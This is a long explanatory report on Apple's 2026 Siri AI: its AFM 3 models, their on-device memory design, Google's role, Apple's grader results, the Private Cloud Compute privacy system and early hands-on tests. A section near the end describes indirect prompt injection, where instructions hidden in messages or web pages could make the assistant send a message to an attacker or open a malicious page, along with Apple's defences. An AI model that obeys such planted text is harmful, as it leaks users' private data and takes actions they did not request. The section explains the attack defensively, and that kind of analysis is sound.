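Training may help more. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user wants, and it reduced the loss with a method aimed at that gap. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li et al., 2026) rewarded a model for withholding an answer when it lacked information, which raised its result from 62.6% to 75.1%. Apple could have trained its own models similarly.

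### Testing Siri AI itself

A search in December 2026 found no controlled test of Siri AI, only hands-on trials. *μ-Bench* (2026) covers 13 voice agents, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, but not Siri. One reason may be that researchers can send thousands of requests to those two models over the internet, but would have to question Siri AI on an Apple device.

Apple built its models with Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.16% in the test by Zhu and colleagues, but Siri AI's success rate could be well above or below that. A benchmark might count a message addressed to the wrong person as a failure, but the user can stop that message if Siri asks for confirmation. If an app's developer has not connected the necessary action, Siri AI can fail at a request that Gemini would handle easily.

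The general pattern is more likely to apply to Siri AI. The models did worse on tasks across several apps than within one, and most did worse when they got the details bit by bit. Siri AI also runs on large language models, so it probably has at least one of these problems.

Researchers could test this directly by filling an iPhone with invented contacts and appointments and giving Siri AI the three jobs from Gurman's example in a single sentence. They would restore the phone to its original state, give Siri AI the same jobs one at a time, and check the calendar and sent messages after each run. They would need to repeat this many times, because an assistant that succeeds 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without a mistake.

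## The models behind Siri AI and Apple's own measurements

Apple has not published a success rate for Siri AI, but it has published its own graders' ratings of the models that Siri AI runs on. The ratings appeared in an article on Apple's machine learning site on the day of the WWDC keynote. The article also describes the five models, which make up AFM 3, the third generation of the Apple Foundation Models.

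| Model | Where it runs | Job |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Basic requests that don't need a server |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the newest devices | Siri's expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On servers with Apple's chips | Harder requests that still need a quick answer |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | On servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
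| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On servers with Nvidia chips | Complex reasoning and using tools as an agent |

AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the same as its predecessor. The iPhone 16, the standard iPhone 17 and some other phones use it because they cannot run AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion.

AFM 3 Core is a dense model and uses all its parameters for every token. AFM 3 Cloud is a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. It therefore needs less computation than a dense model of the same size. Apple introduced the basic design of its server model a year earlier, in the technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple says its changes since then have improved the model's recall of information from long prompts, which should help when Siri AI adds search results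 and earlier messages to a request.

Apple has not disclosed the size of any of the server models, so Gurman's figure of 1.2 trillion parameters is still unconfirmed.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

A phone has a small, fast working memory (DRAM), which open apps share, and larger, slower flash storage, which holds photos and installed apps. A language model normally has to be loaded in full into working memory. This applies even to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its experts for each token, because it may need different ones for the next.

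The space a model takes up depends on how many bits the phone uses to store each parameter. Apple has not given this number for AFM 3 Core Advanced, so the table shows the model's size for two assumed values. Apple's 2025 report gives 2 bits for the earlier on-device model. Two bits can represent only four values, so Apple rounds the parameters during training to let its models adapt to the lower precision.

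| Parameters | Space at 2 bits each (assumed) | Space at 4 bits each (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion | 5 GB | 10 GB |
| 4 billion | 1 GB | 2 GB |
| 1 billion | 0.25 GB | 0.5 GB |

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, all 20 billion parameters would take up about 5 to 10 gigabytes. That is about 40% to 80% of the 12 gigabytes of memory that Apple requires on iPads and Macs, which would leave less room for everything else. To avoid this, Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, which by this estimate take up at most 2 gigabytes.

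In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) ran the model on a MacBook Pro. Apple's licence forbids reverse-engineering its software, so Simon recorded only what the Mac read from storage and how much memory and power it used. The file with the experts was 4.95 gigabytes, or almost exactly 2 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters, which supports the 2-bit assumption. Two seconds after a long request, the model and its safety filters used about 2 gigabytes of memory, a third of it for the filters. A conventional open model of the same class used about 16 gigabytes. An iPhone may manage its memory differently.

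### Why the model chooses experts per prompt

Flash storage is too slow to load new experts for every token. Suppose a request needs experts with 2 billion parameters, which take up 0.5 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, and the storage can deliver 2 gigabytes a second. Loading the experts once for the whole prompt would take a quarter of a second, but replacing all of them at every token would take 25 seconds for a 100-token answer.

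Apple's design is close to the second case. A small, dense part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, which the device loads from flash. Other experts, which Apple calls shared, always stay in memory, so the device has less to load. While the model generates its answer, it selects experts again about every 32 tokens in Simon's measurements. In the example, that would mean four selections and at most one second of loading, or less if some experts stayed the same.

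Apple also sets in advance how many parameters each feature may use. It ran its published speech tests with 1 billion, the lowest setting.

The design builds on Instruction-Following Pruning, which Hou, Chen and colleagues developed at Apple (*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2025). Pruning means removing parts of a model to make it smaller. It is usually permanent, so a model pruned for one mix of tasks may lack what it needs for another. Their method instead keeps the large model intact and selects a different part of it for each prompt.

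They pruned the model's feed-forward layers, which also hold most of the parameters in AFM 3 Core Advanced. In simplified form, such a layer turns its input X into σ(XW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters and σ is a fixed function. The method adds a mask m, a list of ones and zeros, between the two steps:

(σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each number by its entry in the mask. Wherever the mask has a zero, one column of W₁ and one row of W₂ have no effect on the result, so the device can leave them out. A separate network with about 300 million parameters reads the prompt and produces the mask. The researchers trained this network and the language model together, so that the first learned which parts to keep while the second learned to work without the rest.

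In their main experiment, the researchers pruned a 9-billion-parameter model to 3 billion parameters for each prompt, then compared it with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and the full 9-billion-parameter one. On programming tasks, the pruned model averaged 42.0, against 34.3 for the small model and 44.2 for the full one. On planning the use of tools, which resembles what Siri AI has to do, it scored 45.4, against 25.2 and 46.5. Its gain over the small model was much smaller on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, where it scored 31.3, against 27.3 and 38.6. When the researchers started from a larger model, with 12 billion parameters, the planning score fell to 37.5.

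These results help explain why Apple chose this method, but they don't show how good AFM 3 Core Advanced is. The model in the experiment used a third of its parameters, while Apple's uses between 5% and 20%. The researchers also measured speed on graphics processors (GPUs) rather than on a phone. Choosing and loading the parameters took about a tenth of a second on the GPUs, but a phone that has to fetch them from flash storage could take longer.

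The method may also work less well in conversations that change subject. When Hou and colleagues trained on exchanges with several messages, they chose the parameters based on only the first message. Prompts about similar subjects led to similar choices, with maths and physics sharing many parameters that history and law did not use. Someone who asks about physics and then about a contract might therefore get a poorly matched set for the second question. AFM 3 Core Advanced probably has less of this problem because it keeps reselecting its experts.

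Simon found that, on 20 maths problems, the model used about a third of the energy of the best open model tested but was the least accurate of the four. Twenty problems are too few to rank the models reliably, but the result is consistent with Apple's developer guide, which Simon says advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. This is another reason to expect Siri AI to send requests with several dependent actions to a server, even on the newest iPhone.

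### What Google contributed

Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and its article does not mention Gemini. The joint statement in January was more specific, announcing that Apple would base the models on Gemini.

After the keynote, Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told journalists that Apple had used proprietary data to train the four models for its own chips and had "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

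Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A company might give a large model, the teacher, many thousands of requests to shorten an email, then train a smaller model, the student, to produce similar answers. The student can have a completely different design and runs without the teacher after training. An iPhone can therefore benefit from Gemini without running Gemini or sending requests to it.

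MacRumors reasonably concluded that Google's contribution was "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, later attributed these words to Subramanya, presenting a journalist's interpretation as an official statement. Subramanya's own word, "refined", means that an existing model was improved, but he did not say in that remark where the model had come from.

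In its article, Apple says only that all the models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them. Apple trained the models on Google's TPU chips, but it does not say whether it built this foundation from scratch or started with parameters from Google. The companies' January wording, "based on" Gemini, fits starting with Google's parameters a little better, but they could also have used it for models trained on Gemini's outputs.

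Simon found one trace of Google in the finished product. AFM 3 Core Advanced splits text into tokens using the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. A shared vocabulary makes distillation easier because the student can learn from the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token, as well as from the teacher's output text. But Apple would also have needed Google's vocabulary if it had started from Google's parameters, so the finding fits both explanations.

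Apple contributed more to the design of AFM 3 Core Advanced. Its researchers published the pruning method in January 2025, a year before the company's agreement with Google.

AppleInsider went further than Federighi's denial when it wrote that people who use the models "never touch a drop of Google code". Federighi said that Apple did not use the Gemini app or its code on the iPhone, the models that Google offers its own customers, or the systems Google uses to run them. He also ruled out Google Search as the source of Siri's knowledge. His statements leave open whether Apple uses a model that Google made or adapted only for Apple.

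The question matters most for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered the other four models, and MacRumors quoted him on Cloud Pro only as saying that its quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". The Next Web reported that Apple had distilled all five models from Gemini and built them for its own chips, but it was wrong about the chips for Cloud Pro, which Apple optimized for Nvidia's. Apple may have distilled Cloud Pro too, or the model may be much more closely related to Gemini. Either would fit Gurman's January report of a model comparable to Gemini 3. The Next Web noted that no independent benchmark had confirmed Subramanya's comparison.

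For questions about current events, Siri AI uses what Federighi called Apple's World Knowledge Service, which he said the company had been building for several years. This is probably World Knowledge Answers, the web-answer project Bloomberg had reported on earlier.

### How Apple's graders compared the models

Apple's own graders judged the models' answers on how well they followed instructions, how truthful they were and how well they presented the information. For questions about pictures, the graders also judged whether the model had understood the image.

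In the side-by-side tests, Apple gave the same prompts to a new model and its 2025 predecessor and compared their answers. On general text tasks, graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%. They presumably had no preference on the remaining 31.1%.

The new model won 45.6% of comparisons and lost 23.3%, so it won about twice as often as it lost. Excluding ties, it won 66%. The server model did better, winning 64.7% and losing 8.7%, or 88% wins excluding ties. In the table, the last column excludes ties, and the column before it assumes that every prompt without a preference was a tie.

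| Comparison with the earlier version | New preferred | Old preferred | Ties | New model's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Core, images | Not given | Not given | Not given | More than 61% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

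Apple did not treat ties consistently. For AFM 3 Core's understanding of images, it published only the share of decided cases, 61%, which excludes ties. The 45.6% for text includes them. Without ties, the figure for text is 66%, so by that measure the model improved more on text than on images.

Both ways of counting are valid. The share of decided cases measures how often graders chose the new model when they had a preference, while the full figures also show how often people would notice a difference. Graders had no preference on more than half of the image prompts for AFM 3 Cloud, so many users would have been just as happy with the old model's answer. On almost a quarter of text prompts, graders preferred the old on-device model to AFM 3 Core.

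In a second kind of test, graders scored each answer on its own. AFM 3 Cloud scored about 36% higher than its predecessor for overall satisfaction and 21% higher for following instructions. Cloud Pro scored roughly 10% higher than Cloud for satisfaction with text and 14% higher for images and for maths. These are relative improvements, and Apple did not publish the scores behind them, so a 10% improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

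Apple tested text in 25 languages, grouped into four sets, and reported that AFM 3 Cloud's lead held in all of them. The languages included German, Italian and Turkish, which were not among Siri AI's October languages. The models could therefore already handle some text in these three languages in June, so something else, such as Siri's speech or its connections to apps, may have delayed Siri AI's release in them.

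### The speech scores

Apple published only speech results for AFM 3 Core Advanced. Human graders rated its voice and Apple's existing one on a five-point scale. The new voice averaged 4.15 in general use, against 3.87 for the existing one, and 4.24 against 3.82 for conversational text, such as a message read aloud. Apple's samples included walking directions and a group chat about a book club.

Apple says an increase of 0.1 on this scale is already highly noticeable, so gains of 0.28 and 0.42 would be large, but it did not cite evidence for that threshold. The pattern is still plausible. The old voice did slightly worse on casual language than in general use, while the new one did better, and Siri needs casual language for back-and-forth conversation.

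Apple's graders also compared dictated text from the new model and the previous system. They preferred the new model's text for overall quality and on all six details they judged, including punctuation, whether the text kept the speaker's meaning, and how it handled hesitations and self-corrections. This could help people who dictate messages, but dictation is only the first step in a request like the one about Ana's photo.

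### What comparisons with an older model leave out

A preference score compares a model with its predecessor, so a reliable model and an unreliable one can get similar scores. Suppose an old model gets 10% of a set of hard questions right and the new one gets 40%. Graders prefer a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise call a tie. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the new model wins on 36% of the questions and loses on 6%, which means it wins 86% of the comparisons that aren't ties. On an easier set, the old model might get 85% right and the new one 98%, and the new model would then win 90% of those comparisons. AFM 3 Cloud's 88% is between these two results, even though the new model gets 60% of the questions wrong in the first example and 2% in the second.

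The scores also don't show how Apple's models compare with Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT, because Apple did not include those models in its comparisons. They don't show how much better AFM 3 Cloud is than AFM 3 Core either, because Apple compared each with a different predecessor, and a big win may be partly due to a weak predecessor.

Apple also did not publish enough about the tests for outsiders to judge them. It did not say how it chose the prompts, how many there were, or whether the graders knew which answer came from the new model. The margin of error on AFM 3 Core's 66% would be about nine percentage points either way if the figure came from 100 decided cases, and about three if it came from 1,000. Apple chose what to test and which results to publish, though its graders may well have been careful and fair.

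Apple did not publish results for carrying out several requests from one prompt or keeping track of a long conversation, the two abilities at the centre of Gurman's reports. Good answers to single prompts are weak evidence of either ability, because in experiments by Laban and colleagues, models that did very well on complete instructions often failed when given the same details bit by bit. Apple says that it evaluates every feature the models power and that it reported only a few of the results, so it very likely has unreleased success rates for Siri AI.

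### The technical report

In June, Apple promised updated evaluations and benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". A search in December 2026 did not find it. The search could have missed a recent publication, but the report had probably not appeared by October 25, when Simon published the measurements. Simon wrote that Apple had not released a model card, the standard description of a model, for AFM 3 Core Advanced. Simon had to piece one together from Apple's scattered statements and the tests on the Mac.

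Apple had been quicker the year before, when it announced its second-generation models on June 9, 2025, then released the technical report on July 17 and revised the announcement's figures to match (Apple, 2025). The 2025 report also used public benchmarks, which outsiders can run, and compared Apple's models with other companies' open models. In its summary of the report, Apple said its on-device and server models each matched or surpassed open models of similar size.

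A similar report on AFM 3 would make it easier to compare Apple's models with competitors' models. It could also update the June scores, which Apple said reflected the models "at their current stage of development". Apple planned to keep improving the models during the beta period, so those released with iOS 27 in September may have been better than the ones its graders tested.

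## The privacy design and what outsiders can check

Apple has published much more about how its servers protect users' data than about how well Siri AI works. This protection matters more than it did with the old Siri because Siri AI may now send harder requests to a server, along with parts of the user's messages and mail.

Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a blog post from the day after the announcement, gives the example of planning a business dinner for six. An assistant goes through the user's messages to find out when the guests are free and what they can eat. One guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper. The messages may also reveal that he is having an affair, which the assistant can read about even though it has nothing to do with the dinner. Mike has no say in this because the messages are on someone else's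 phone.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Apple's iMessage uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. A language model running on a server has to read a request to answer it, so the user's data must be readable on that server while the model works.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced its server system of the same name (PCC), explained why ordinary cloud security was not good enough to protect users' requests. A cloud company may promise not to keep requests, but outsiders can't check, and a software update might start recording them by accident. The user's phone can't tell whether the server is running the software that the company claims. Administrators can usually log in to a server during an outage and may accidentally copy personal data while fixing the problem, and criminals who steal an administrator's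 password can copy the data deliberately.

Apple set five requirements for PCC.

| Requirement | Meaning | One way Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs | The server changes the encryption keys for its storage at every restart, so old data becomes unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, rather than promises or staff rules | The equipment that routes requests has no keys to decrypt them |
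| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even in an emergency | The servers have no remote login |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the whole system | Apple removes identifying details from the information used for routing |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Apple lists every version in a public log |

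### A request from the phone to the server and back

Before a phone can use PCC, it has to prove that it is allowed to, preferably without revealing whose phone it is. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The phone identifies itself to one Apple service, which signs a long-lasting ticket. A separate service checks the ticket and issues a batch of one-time tokens. The phone then attaches one token to each request.

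Apple uses a method called blind signatures to sign the ticket and the tokens without seeing them. This is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a document the signer can't read.

This simplified example uses small numbers, and each result is the remainder after division by 33. The numbers in real keys have hundreds of digits. Suppose Apple signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd. The phone needs a signature on 4. It picks a random number, 2, and sends Apple 4 × 2³ = 32. Apple computes 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32, and sends that back. The phone divides it by 2 and gets 16, which is a valid signature on 4 because 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. Apple has seen only 32, so when a phone later presents 4 and 16, Apple can't tell which phone it signed them for.

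Next, the equipment that distributes the work suggests several servers that are likely to be free, without receiving information that identifies the phone's owner. Each server provides an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The proof contains a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. The phone looks for this fingerprint in the public log and sends the server nothing if the fingerprint is missing. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.

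The phone then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it, and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the request, while the server that reads the request can't see the address. This separation works only if Apple and the relay's operator don't share addresses with each other.

At the other end, a gateway checks the one-time token and passes on the encrypted request. A server decrypts it, checks the ticket, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

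Apple's security guide for PCC has a chapter on a "Multi-Turn Agent", which keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a persistent connection, according to a copy of the contents page by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. A server therefore seems to remember part of a conversation between requests. Follow-up questions would be awkward if it deleted everything after each answer. To meet Apple's own requirement, it would have to delete what it remembers once the conversation is over.

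### The extension to Google Cloud

PCC originally ran only in Apple's data centres, on Apple's chips. On the day of the 2026 WWDC keynote, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it was extending PCC to Google Cloud for the most demanding requests, such as those that require a model to use several tools. Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*.

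The Google servers use confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates and encrypts data even while a program is working on it. This should prevent the machine's owner from reading the data. Intel's TDX feature protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. Nvidia's version protects the data on its Blackwell GPUs, which run the model. Google's Titan chip checks that nobody has tampered with the server's hardware or startup software.

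Apple decided that a protected virtual machine was not enough, because someone who controls a server can sometimes work out secrets indirectly, for instance from how long a calculation takes. Apple therefore also applies its rules to the software outside the virtual machine, so that researchers can inspect it and Google's staff get no special access. Google and Apple developed an open-source version of that outer software for this purpose, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

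Every attestation depends on a root of trust, which is usually a chip. If that chip had a flaw or a backdoor, a tampered server could pass as genuine. For any component that could leak user data, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent manufacturers, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

A ledger lists all the Google hardware that belongs to PCC, and nobody can delete an entry without being noticed. This makes it harder to add an unregistered machine to the system. It helps less if someone tampered with a machine before Apple and Google registered it.

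In June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). At level 0, users rely on a company's policies. Level 1 adds systems that auditors can examine, level 2 adds anonymity and public verification, and level 3 adds defences against indirect leaks and hardware tampering. Apple drew up the scale, so it is unsurprising that level 3 closely matches the company's description of PCC.

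Nvidia promised in its announcement that "no one, not even the system's builders" could look at users' conversations. Cryptography Engineering was more measured. It called the details of the extension "just a bit vague" but said the protection was probably good enough to keep Apple and Google out. That judgement seems fair, given that the design was public before outsiders had been able to test much of the system.

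### Whether Apple finished the rollout

Apple did not have all these protections in place in June. It wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, and promised to update the security guide later in the year. A search in December 2026 found no statement that Apple had completed the protections. It may have finished them by Siri AI's release in September without announcing it.

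Apple revised the guide on July 7 and again on August 14, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). After the July revision, the contents page listed chapters on agents, speech and image generation, but none on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* lists the August version as still current on October 21. The tracker appears to follow only the contents page, so it could have missed a change inside a chapter. But a new system in another company's data centres would probably need its own chapter, so Apple had most likely not published the promised update by October 21.

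### What the academic study found

The most detailed outside study of PCC appeared in May 2026, before Apple announced Siri AI or the move to Google Cloud. The study, by Dittmar and colleagues, examined whether Apple's devices followed the published design. Apple publishes the server software in compiled form, which is hard to read, and releases only part of the source code. Outsiders also can't rebuild the software from source to confirm that the two match.

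The researchers therefore reverse-engineered the programs that a Mac mini uses to send requests. They switched off some of the Mac's security protections so they could change the tokens and watch the programs run. They then confirmed on an iPhone for security research that iOS 26.2 used the same programs.

The devices did follow the main steps of Apple's design, but the tokens were less anonymous than they could have been. Each one-time token contains a number that the device calculates from the ticket and a random value called a salt:

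token number = SHA-256(ticket, salt)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns its input into a fingerprint. Someone who had the ticket, the salt and the tokens could repeat the calculation and find out which requests belonged together. Apple sends these only to the server that processes the request, so an attacker would first have to break into that server.

Other tests showed that Apple's checks were looser than documented. Tokens from one Mac worked with a ticket from another, although Apple had written in its documentation that the servers would check that they matched. A one-time token worked two to five times. The servers also accepted a ticket after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros.

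These faults are mostly a problem for Apple, which uses the tokens to limit who can use its servers and how much. None of them let the researchers read another person's request. But the source code Apple had published included the missing signature check, so someone who had only read the code would have thought the servers performed it. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

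Dittmar and colleagues also found that the system did not tell users when it sent a request to PCC and offered no setting to keep everything on the device. In macOS 15.4, the Mac could proofread a text locally but needed the server to summarize one.

To test whether the servers kept earlier requests, the researchers wrote a chat program that sent each new message without the earlier ones. The answers did not depend on previous requests, as one would expect if Apple deletes the data. But the test can't rule out that a server stores requests without using them in its answers.

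The researchers used the same program to run public benchmarks on the server model between December 2025 and early March 2026. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for which Apple had published scores. When they showed the model five solved examples before each question, as Apple had in 2024, they got a noticeably lower score than Apple's. The model did much better when they gave it no examples and asked it to reason step by step, scoring between Apple's figures for 2024 and 2025.

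Apple had not necessarily exaggerated. The researchers thought different settings were the main cause of the gap, and Apple may have tested a slightly different model or set of questions. The model was clearly behind competitors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led it by 16.7% to 22.8% on MMLU, and the best models were even further ahead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. On some MMLU-Pro questions, Apple's model kept reasoning in circles and never answered, typically after about 22 seconds.

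These results apply to a predecessor of the models behind Siri AI. Repeating the tests on the new models would take some effort, since each ticket allowed only about 1,000 requests and the researchers had to collect tickets from several devices.

### What attestation proves

A phone uses an attestation to check which software a server is running. That software may still have flaws, and the phone would send its data to a server running a flawed version as long as Apple had approved and logged that version.

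Apple has already paid for the discovery of one such flaw. In July 2026, the security company Sentry announced in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) a $150,000 award to its founder, Drinor Selmanaj. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), Selmanaj had exploited an error in a server's start-up check and diverted data linked to AI requests to his own machine. The case shows that PCC can fail, but also that outsiders can find its faults and have a reason to report them.

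Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can download each version of the server software, run it in a simulated server on a Mac, and read the source code of some important parts. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. For the Google servers, it has promised research tools and access to real machines in a special research mode.

However, Apple's 2024 rules allow up to 90 days between adding a software version to the log and publishing it. Phones can use the new version during that time, so it may handle real requests before researchers can examine it.

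Apple also pays for independent audits. Its certification page, updated in July, lists reports on how the company sets up, checks and protects PCC servers. The latest covers the 12 months to April 2026, before Apple announced the Google extension. The auditor gave no opinion on Apple's AI services.

Attestation also does not make the model's answers more reliable. Siri AI could read the wrong email and give the wrong time for a flight even if the server ran the right software and deleted the email afterwards.

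### Where the protection ends

PCC protects data only while it is inside the system. An assistant that plans a dinner also has to look for restaurants, book a table and invite the guests. Cryptography Engineering warned that the assistant might send a long list of facts about the guests to a search engine or another chatbot, whose operator could then learn from years of private messages.

A reader replied below the post that this was partly a misunderstanding. The reader, who admitted to having lost track of the sources, said Siri's models have no access to the public internet and get their general knowledge from an index that Apple maintains. This fits Federighi's statement that Siri AI uses Apple's World Knowledge Service rather than Google Search. The worry about search queries therefore applies less to Siri AI than to assistants in general, though a restaurant's booking app still needs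 the guest's name and the time of the reservation.

In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session, engineers told developers that PCC's guarantees do not cover data that an app sends to another provider's model. The same should apply when a Siri user chooses ChatGPT.

The systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government demanded something of Google that it could not demand of Apple. If the design works, Google would have no readable data to hand over. A government might instead order Apple to change the software, which British law may allow, according to Cryptography Engineering. Phones would accept the changed version only if it appeared in the public log, so Apple could hardly keep the change completely secret, but the log could not prevent it.

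### Instructions hidden in messages and web pages

PCC also can't stop indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in someone else's text. Apple's engineers cited the programmer Simon Willison, who says the most dangerous combination, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", is access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Siri AI has all three, since it can search the user's mail, read incoming messages and send new ones.

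Apple distinguishes two kinds of harm. An attacker might change the details of an action the user requested, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. Or the attacker might trigger a different action, such as opening a malicious page when the user only wanted a summary of an email.

Besides asking for confirmation and requiring the user to unlock the phone, Apple recommends two safeguards for the text itself. An app can mark text from outsiders as untrusted, so that the model treats it as information rather than instructions. It can also remove sensitive details before the text reaches the model. Apple acknowledged that an attacker may be able to write text that the model follows despite the marking. Removal is more dependable because the model can't leak what it never received, but it would help little when the user has asked Siri about those details. Apple said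 it had used some of these safeguards in Siri AI but didn't specify which.

Crosley, in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, reports from his own transcript of the privacy session that only one tightly restricted program on the device can collect user data for PCC, and that Siri asks for permission again if a conversation requires new data. These prompts give the user a chance to notice that something is wrong. But people use an assistant to save time, and after many prompts they may approve the next one without reading it.

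## Hands-on tests before and after release

Checking Apple's privacy design takes expert knowledge, but anyone with a recent iPhone can test whether Siri AI does what they ask. Journalists and users began testing it in June 2026 with the developer versions and continued with the public version from September 14. Apple kept changing the software in between, so a fault found in June may have been gone by September.

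### The Super Bowl test of January 2025

The best baseline for the old Siri is a test published in One Foot Tsunami's *Not So Super, Apple* (2025). On January 22, 2025, the blogger Paul Kafasis asked his iPhone who had won Super Bowl XIII, and Siri named the Philadelphia Eagles, who had won Super Bowl LII. He then asked once about each Super Bowl from I to LX. Siri named the right winner for 20 of the 58 games played by then, or 34%, and wrongly named the Eagles for 33 of the others.

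Kafasis's spreadsheet, One Foot Tsunami's *Super Bowl Results* (2025), shows that the 34% score includes two doubtful answers he counted as correct. For Super Bowl X, Siri described the previous year's game, which the same team had also won. For Super Bowl XI, it named the Las Vegas Raiders, who played in Oakland at the time. If both answers are counted as wrong, the score falls to 31%.

The phone ran iOS 18.2.1 with Apple Intelligence switched on. Kafasis also tried some of the questions on a test version of iOS 18.3 and on a Mac with the old Siri, and got the same wrong answers. *Siri Super Bowl Regression* (2025) quotes Gruber as writing that other answer engines handled such questions "with aplomb", though he had not tried all 60.

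Kafasis asked about every game, so he could not pick only the ones that made Siri look bad. But he did choose the subject after Siri had failed at it. *Siri Will Never Win the Super Bowl* argues that such factual questions are endless and that no assistant will ever get them all right. That is a good reason not to treat 34% as the old Siri's general success rate, since people also use it for timers and phone calls. Still, the test takes only ten minutes, and repeating it on Siri AI would give a direct comparison. Two searches found nobody who had done so.

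### Before the release

Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims* (2026) is the most thorough early test. Its writer used the first developer version for a week and repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with different questions.

In the keynote, Rockwell had asked about a singer's concert in San Francisco. The Cult of Mac writer tried a similar question, asking where Alice Merton was playing live. Siri AI found no upcoming dates in the United States and missed a festival in Germany that Merton's website listed for June 23. ChatGPT also got this wrong. Siri AI did better with a question about a Phoebe Bridgers show in Detroit. It found the show, explained how to get tickets, handled a request for a reminder about the ticket lottery, and played one of her new songs.

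For the party demonstration, the writer asked for dishes inspired by a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati, and for the dessert from a party "a while back". Siri AI found the right dessert but dated the party to six years earlier instead of the previous month. It then made a menu and a shopping list, but the list had no quantities. For the chili, it included ground beef but no beans, tomato sauce or onions. A pass-or-fail score would probably count the list as a success, even though it was too incomplete to cook from.

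In the third demonstration, on a Mac, Siri AI compared brochures for two 1980s computers, found a related email from a reader and drafted a message to that reader. The writer concluded that Siri AI had done as well in nearly all the tests as it had in Apple's examples, but also listed some errors from that week. Siri AI mistook an arena in Athens, Ohio, for a museum in Athens, Georgia, and found only two of the 49 computers listed in a spreadsheet.

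Bhutani (2026) gave both assistants the same everyday tasks for the Android Authority article *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*. Bhutani first had to join a Siri AI waitlist, so Gurman's hint that there would be one was right, at least for the developer version.

One task was to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it was open at the weekend and arrange lunch there. Siri AI found the name and opening hours, then drafted an email to the acquaintance when Bhutani asked. Gemini got the opening hours right but found neither the text message nor a test invitation that Bhutani had sent by email. It also wrote its reply in the chat instead of creating an email ready to send. The whole attempt took about five minutes.

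The comparison mostly shows the advantage of an assistant that can search an index of the phone's messages. Gemini may be just as good at deciding what to do with a message once it has one. Bhutani also asked both assistants to plan the day, and Siri AI found overdue tasks in an email from the work-planning service Asana.

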